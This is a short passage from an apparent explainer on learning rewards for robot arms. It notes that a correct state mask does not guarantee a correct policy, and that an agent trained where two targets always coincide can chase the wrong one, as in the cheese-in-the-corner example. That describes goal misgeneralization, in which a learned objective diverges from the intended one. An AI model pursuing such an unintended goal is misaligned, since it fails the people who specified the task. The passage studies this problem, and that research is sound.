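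The designer doesn't need to know which correlation will mislead the robot, but must describe the state as separate, named quantities and give a usable instruction. A correct mask also doesn't guarantee a correct policy, and Hwang and colleagues did not train a policy with the learned rewards. If an arm were trained with such a reward while its gripper and block targets always coincided, it would still earn the same reward by following either one, just as an agent could earn the same reward by seeking the cheese or the corner when the cheese was always in the corner.
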